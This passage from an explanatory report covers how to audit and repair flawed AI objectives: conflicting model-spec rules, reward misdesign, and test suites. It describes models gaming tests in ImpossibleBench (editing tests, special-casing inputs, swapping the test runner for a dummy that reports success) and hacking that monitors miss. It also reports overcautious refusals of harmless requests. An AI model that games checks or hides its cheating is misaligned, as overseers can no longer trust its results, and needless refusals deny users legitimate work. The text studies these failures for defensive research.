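Counting "ambiguous" verdicts as failures is also a problem, because the 5.1 percent then mixes scenarios in which every answer seems to be forbidden with others in which the judges could not tell. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet could not decide whether a disclaimer made an answer to a sensitive request safe enough. Such a verdict is reasonable evidence that a rule is unclear, but it does not show that the answer broke the rule. An investigator looking for contradictions should count only definite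 violations.

### Unclear rules or difficult scenarios

Disagreement and violations could both rise because some scenarios are harder. A difficult request may cause the models to disagree and also lead more of them to break a clear rule.

Violations of every sort were more common where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, but a rough check of the published figures gives little sign that strong disagreement raised the share that were unanimous. Among scenarios with at least one flagged answer, all five answers were flagged in 4.6 percent of the random scenarios (1.1 out of 23.9) and 6.2 percent of those with strong disagreement (5.1 out of 82.1). With samples of this size, the difference could easily be chance.

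This does not refute the argument. If the rules were sound, more varied answers should have made unanimous failure rarer among the scenarios with a violation, but they did not. Harder scenarios could have cancelled out that effect, though. To tell whether flawed rules or difficulty explains the result, an investigator would need to compare scenarios of similar difficulty, for instance by having people rate how hard each request is to answer well under the rules.

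A more direct test is to look for one answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues checked only the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's specification, but they also had answers from seven other models. If the judges passed any of those, the rules would not contradict each other in that scenario. If all twelve failed, a person could still try to write a compliant answer.

The method is most useful for deciding which scenarios to read first. The researchers identified 26,295 distinct scenarios with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. If 5.1 percent of these have five flagged answers, a small team would have about 1,300 to review, which is feasible. The paper supports its diagnosis with examples, so the share of those scenarios that contain a real flaw in the rules is still unknown.

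### Later tests of models against their rules

Other audits measure how well models follow their existing rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers one principle at a time, again with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution in 84 percent of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification in 79 percent. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important principles, including the one on regulated advice, such as financial advice.

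A low score of this kind could come from the model or from the rule. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked how a bank's software decides who gets a loan, and the answer gave a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the answer complied with that same rule on regulated advice, while o3 flagged it for not including a disclaimer. If capable judges cannot agree on what the rule requires, some of GPT-4.1's violations may come from the rule's wording.

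In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the specification (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each prompt has its own short rubric. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply with exactly one haiku, and the user asks for three. Only a single haiku passes, because the developer's instruction has more authority than the user's. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking.

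GPT-5 Thinking, the top-scoring model, also graded the answers, including its own. Some of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Most of the prompts are everyday requests, while Zhang and colleagues built theirs around conflicts, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

Guo and Wolfe write that the specification should in theory be enough for the grader, but that adding a rubric made grading more accurate. An investigator could therefore grade the same answers with and without the rubric. Where the verdict changes, either the grader misread the specification or the specification does not make its authors' intention clear.

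*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) raises a different concern about tests that make models choose between values. The researchers asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these neutral answers at least 48.2 percent of the time, and some always did. A forced choice would have recorded a firm preference in all those cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to these questions raised the correlation between the values it claimed and the values it acted on in practical dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

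This problem is less likely to affect Zhang and colleagues' results because their models wrote free-form answers and the scale has a midpoint. But they designed their requests to push a model towards one side, and two models with no firm preference may go different ways by chance. Drawing several answers from each model would show whether answers vary more between models than within each model.

### Revisions to the published rules

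Zhang and colleagues tested the specification of April 2025. OpenAI has revised it at least five times since, and some of the changes affect their examples. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of September 2025 gave the specification's unbreakable rules more authority than system instructions, when previously the two had been equal. It also introduced "safe completion", a style of refusal that should be more helpful and more open about where the limits are. This gives a grader some basis for preferring self-defence advice to a bare refusal. The revision came out a month before the study, so it was not a response to it.

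In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to requests like the vaccine essay. It also removed guidance written for older models that did not reason before answering.

The largest change came in October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The company also dropped most of its rules on style. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the new balance.

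In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the five values often conflict. He thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers and models can't learn from them how to handle hard cases. If he is right, models should still disagree on scenarios where the values conflict. With fewer specific rules, more of their varied answers may also comply, which would move some scenarios from the right-hand column of the table to the left without making the models behave more consistently.

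There is little independent advice on how to write such rules. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers some and lists eight open problems.

### Sorting a red team's findings

When a red team finds a bad answer, someone has to decide whether the rules were missing or contradictory, the model failed to follow a clear rule, or the model could not do what the rule required. OpenAI does not publish a procedure with exactly these categories, but its accounts of how it tests and revises the specification describe most of the steps.

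The first step is to check whether the grader's verdict is correct. For every prompt in OpenAI's test, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compared those labels with the grader's results. When the two differed, Guo and Wolfe looked for an error in the rubric, a misreading by the grader or a mistake in the human label. A red team can do the same before attributing a failure to the model or the rules.

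The reviewers then check whether the written rules determine how the model should answer. OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. A red team can test this by giving the rules and the prompt to several people who have not seen the model's answer. If they find no rule that applies, or write different answers that all seem to comply, a rule is missing or too coarse. If every answer they write breaks at least one rule, and the levels of authority don't determine which rule takes precedence, the rules contradict each other.

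If the reviewers agree on what the rules require, the next step is to examine the model. OpenAI gives four reasons why a model may depart from its specification. Training may lag behind a new rule, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, cannot cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model fails in new situations. Lag is the easiest to check, by comparing the dates of the rule and the model. OpenAI usually writes its rules up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so some violations are expected.

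One harmless request in Zhang and colleagues' data was for code using a standard feature of the programming language Rust called "unsafe". The larger models refused, while the smaller ones recognised that the request was harmless. The smaller models' answers show that the task was not too difficult, so the refusals probably came from safety training that had generalised too broadly.

A refusal may come from a separate safety filter rather than from the model. Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, an ordinary academic subject. Zhang and colleagues traced such refusals mainly to a filter that Anthropic ran with that model. Changing the rules or retraining the model would not have removed refusals caused by the filter.

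As with other objectives, the team can test whether the model is able to do a task by asking for the required behaviour directly, here with the rule stated in the prompt. A model that still fails probably lacks the ability or the information, but prompt instructions do not always work, so it may fail at a task it can do. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its instructions. The models' choices often matched the ranking no better than before, and the Claude models' choices matched it less well.

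A model rarely knows who the user is or what they plan to do with an answer, so it can break a rule that depends on those facts even when it reasons well from what it has. Such a failure is easy to mistake for disobedience. OpenAI writes some of its more specific rules to make up for this missing information. Other rules made up for the limited ability of earlier models, such as the advice to show their working before giving the answer to a hard calculation. Newer models learned to do this in training.

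The October revision makes part of this sorting harder. The specification's list of risks used to separate misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, but it now groups both as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. A red team needs the distinction because a model could delete a file by mistake or to avoid oversight, and both would break the same rule.

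## Finding the faulty part, repairing it and checking the repair

Often only one part of an objective favours a failure, such as one term in a reward function, one check in a test suite, one entry in an answer key or one clause in a specification. Once the investigator knows that avoiding the failure lowers the best attainable score, they must then find the part responsible. Most of this work needs no new training, because the investigator can re-score behaviour that solvers have already produced.

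### Comparing scores part by part

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and 1 point each time it touches a checkpoint, and loses 0.1 points per step. The designers added two checkpoints to guide it along the route. Every robot they train circles between the checkpoints until its 100 steps run out, touching one every four steps. A hand-written policy delivers the parcel in 20 steps and touches each checkpoint once. The two scores break down as follows:

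| Part of the reward | Looping | Delivering | Lead of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Checkpoints | 25 | 2 | +23 |
| Steps | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | +5 |

Only the checkpoint reward favours looping. The investigator can now re-score both runs under edited rewards, along with a tighter loop in which the robot steps on and off one checkpoint and touches it 50 times:

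| Edit | Loop, 25 touches | Loop, 50 touches | Delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Drop the step cost | 25 | 50 | 12 |
| Halve the checkpoint reward | 2.5 | 15 | 9 |
| Pay for each checkpoint once | −8 | −9 | 10 |

With the step penalty removed, the loop still scores higher than the delivery, so that edit isn't worth retraining with. Halving the checkpoint reward makes the recorded loop score lower than the delivery, but the tighter loop then scores 15, which is higher than the delivery. Stepping on and off a checkpoint earns half a checkpoint reward per step, minus the 0.1 penalty. With unlimited time, a long enough loop would therefore outscore the delivery at any checkpoint reward above 0.2. Rewarding each checkpoint only once limits the total from checkpoints to 2 points however long the robot loops, so this is the edit to retrain with.

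Re-scoring can rule out an edit, but it cannot prove that an edit works, because new solvers may do something that nobody has recorded.

The comparison is clearest when the two runs differ only in the failure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend changing a failing run only as much as needed to remove the bad behaviour. If the original scores higher than the edited copy, the reward probably has a loophole.

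To find the fault in a test suite, the investigator runs each check separately on a solution known to be correct. On the Pylint task, this would reveal the import of a function that isn't mentioned in the user's report. If two checks reject a correct solution, removing only one of them doesn't change the final grade, so the investigator needs the result of every check.

A learned reward model has no written terms to compare. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that drives the hacking. Developers can then retrain the language model on the clean part alone, or subtract the hacking part as a penalty.

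Another clue is when the failure began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI agent searches saved versions of a model for a suspicious habit, then narrows down the interval in which the habit appeared. This worked in three cases, mostly with habits visible in the wording or layout of answers. In a fourth case the agent compared only the first and last versions, which can reveal a habit but not when it started. Once investigators know the interval, they can check which part of the score rose during it.

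### Checks that need no trained solver

Some flaws can be found before anyone trains a policy on the reward. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. One check tests whether a reward function ranks two outcomes in the order almost everyone would. They calculated the reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do this, seven scored the crash higher.

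Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Let *p* be the chance of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Then

score(parked) = *p* × score(success) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash).

With invented scores of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash, *p* is 0.9, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in ten. By this measure, even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

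Knox and colleagues also look for rewards given for how a task is done instead of for its outcome, like the robot's checkpoint reward. They found such rewards in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They also check for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, but treat these as warnings, not as proof of a flaw.

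A single wrong ranking proves that a reward is flawed, but a few correct rankings are weak evidence that the rest are correct. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from these manual checks. The review considers it impractical to verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic validation.

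### Using the written reward as evidence of intent

To repair a reward, the investigator needs some account of what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about this. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If *w* is the written reward and *u* the intended one, then

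P(*w* | *u*) ∝ exp(β*V*),

where *V* is the average score, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intention.

If two intentions would lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, we can't tell from the written reward which one the designers had. Suppose the delivery robot's designers tested it only on one-way streets, where it could touch each checkpoint just once. Rewarding every touch and rewarding each checkpoint only once would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written rule is no evidence that they wanted repeated touches.

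Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the robot then faces maps where 5 percent of the cells are lava, which the reward does not cover. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. Robots that considered many rewards fitting the training map and planned for the worst of them entered lava less often. The problem was much harder when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

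Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of this kind of caution, which is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. An investigator can use the method in the same way, by asking the designer about the parts of the reward that made no difference in the original tests.

Inferring intent from indirect evidence is unreliable more generally. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a person's goals from their actions, but several reward functions typically fit the same actions (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate, 2024). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed link between goals and actions can lead to very large errors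 in the inferred reward. Inverse reward design starts from a written reward instead of actions, but it also relies on a simple model of how people make choices, so it is probably vulnerable to such errors too.

### Automatic repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate much of the process for hand-written rewards. They keep the written reward and train a network to add a correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, pair its runs with those of a reference policy, and collect judgements of which run in each pair is better. Then they adjust the correction to fit all the judgements collected so far.

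The correction follows two rules. If the written reward ranks a pair of runs correctly, the correction stays close to zero for both. If the reward ranks them wrongly, the correction mainly lowers the score of the worse run. Raising the score of the better run would fit the judgement equally well, but it would teach the policy to copy the reference. In the tomato-watering gridworld, where the reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes, policies trained without these rules went to the same tomatoes and neglected others.

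Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on that gridworld and on flawed reward functions for traffic, Covid restrictions and insulin. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward function from scratch. In the gridworld, a reward function learned from 1,800 judgements rewarded every entry into a tomato cell instead of only the first, so the policy stayed on one tomato. The delivery robot's checkpoint reward has the same flaw.

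A simulation based on the true reward supplied the judgements, 361 to 6,241 per round. Few projects could collect that many from experts, and people might make different mistakes from the simulation. The method can also stop too early. In a small constructed example, one correction produced a policy that beat the reference but was not the best possible. The reward then ranked the two correctly, so further comparisons led to no more corrections.

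Repairing a test suite usually means adding a test that rejects a known wrong solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write such tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the developers' own fix, for instance because they imported from the wrong path or checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour. In one version of the experiment, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one of those seven repairs.

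After a repair, therefore, the reference solution must still succeed and the known failure must now fail. With both checks, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public set of training data. The same rule applies to the delivery robot, since an edit that stops the loop by removing the net reward for every delivery would be useless.

### Measuring the hit rate with planted flaws

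To find out how often the method works, an investigator needs objectives whose flaws are known. The investigator can take a set of sound tasks, plant flaws in some of them, and have someone apply the method without knowing which tasks were changed. The hit rate is the share of planted flaws this person finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged tasks they wrongly flag.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) planted flaws in coding tests to measure how often models cheat. They made two versions of each task. One changes a single expected answer, for example from a correct 4 to an incorrect 5. The other keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. They instructed the model to follow the task description and to stop and report any faulty test, so a model that passes has violated its instructions.

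The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. A language model planted the flaws, so Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the developers' fix and an unchanged copy of the code, both of which should fail. They removed the tasks where at least one passed, which were 8.8 percent of those with a changed answer and 3.4 percent of those with a contradiction. They could not check the contest problems this way because those lack standard solutions.

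GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 percent of the contest problems with one changed test answer. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, created objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted calls so that their code returned different outputs for the same input. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

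Such cheating hides flaws from anyone looking for tasks that every solver fails. The planted flaws reject correct solutions, so honest solvers fail and cheats pass. If five solvers each cheated successfully on 54 percent of the contradictory tasks, independently, all five would fail only about 2 percent of them. The figure would be higher if the solvers often cheated on the same tasks, but the method would still miss many flaws.

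Better instructions greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent. At that rate, five independent solvers would all fail about 62 percent of the flawed tasks, and the flags would point to others. On the contradictory contest problems, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks, which would cause more false alarms.

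An investigator could instead use an AI monitor to identify the cheats and count them as failures. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a model kept the behaviour it was supposed to change, and the monitor missed the cheat because the model described it as backward compatibility.

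Studying exploits requires a different kind of planted flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds known loopholes to text games, such as a hidden file that contains the solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does much the same for command-line tasks. The software records any use of the loophole, so nobody has to judge whether a run was a hack.

Automatic detectors are another option, but they miss some hacking and raise some false alarms. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports that a set of detectors found 81.7 percent of the reward hacking across 15 environments, and that 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. These figures measure how well the detectors recognise hacking, which is easier than finding the faulty part of the reward.

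A hit rate on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, and the models then hacked more often on ImpossibleBench and other tests. They designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS-120b replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. In other environments, the trained models missed loopholes that the researchers had expected them to use every time.

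### Checking the repair

After a repair, the investigator trains new solvers from scratch, because the old ones learned under the old objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2023 work by McKinney and colleagues in which rewards learned from human feedback sometimes failed when used to train new policies. The rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired did better, bringing new policies with different random seeds close to the best attainable performance on the traffic, Covid and insulin tasks.

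With longer training, performance held up or improved on the traffic and Covid tasks but eventually deteriorated on the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is a sensible precaution, but the insulin reward still has a flaw that stronger optimisation exposes. Anyone who expects to train for longer should include longer training in the check.

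Some of the new solvers should also be more capable. Rajan asked two Claude models to write fixes for 49 SWE-bench tasks that would pass the tests but behave differently from the developers' fix. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8 percent over three runs. Some of these fixes may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the task describes, the figures are 8.2 and 21.8 percent. On either count, an investigator who checked a repair only with Sonnet 4 would have missed more than half of the weak tests.

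Even a laborious repair can leave many flaws. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version with Sonnet 5.5 and found wrong solutions that passed on 23 of them. One solution was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

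A repair may also replace the old failure with a new one. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a monitor could detect some forms of hacking but not others. When the researchers penalised the hacking it detected, policies converged on a high rate of hacking it could not detect. The repair would have looked successful to anyone who checked only for the original failure.

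A large flaw can also hide a smaller one. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor records a delivery as soon as the parcel reaches the customer's gate. Dropping the parcel there after 15 steps scores 10.5 points, while carrying it to the door in 20 steps scores 10. No robot would have learned to do this while looping scored 15 or more. Once the designers reward each checkpoint only once, dropping the parcel at the gate becomes the highest-scoring strategy. The investigator therefore has to watch the new solvers and again compare their runs with the reference solution part by part.

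Repeated repairs can fit an objective too closely to the solvers used for testing. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight groups that answered had trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the reward and tried again. A reward designed this way may work only for that algorithm and length of training. To guard against this, an investigator can set aside some types of solver and use them only for a final check. If those solvers fail and the investigator edits the objective in response, the next final check needs different ones.

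Even if none of 20 independently trained solvers fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Flaws that stay hidden

The method starts from failures, so it cannot find a flaw that no current solver exploits. Today's strongest solvers may miss a loophole that later ones will find, just as the small networks missed one in the traffic task.

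Investigators can find some of these flaws without waiting for a better solver. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in 780 ways, and ran them through the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when every location was missing. Earlier attacks by AI models had not exploited any of these five. But this approach reveals a flaw only if someone thinks to plant the kind of error that the grader misses.

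Other flaws stay hidden because the reference solution shares them. If a driving reward ignores passengers' comfort and the reference driver also brakes hard, comparing the policy's run with the reference run will not reveal the missing term. Flaws can also appear only in situations that nobody has tested, as in Lavaland, where the training map gave the designer no reason to think about lava. And if the investigators share the designers' mistaken idea of a good result, they will record the failure as a success.
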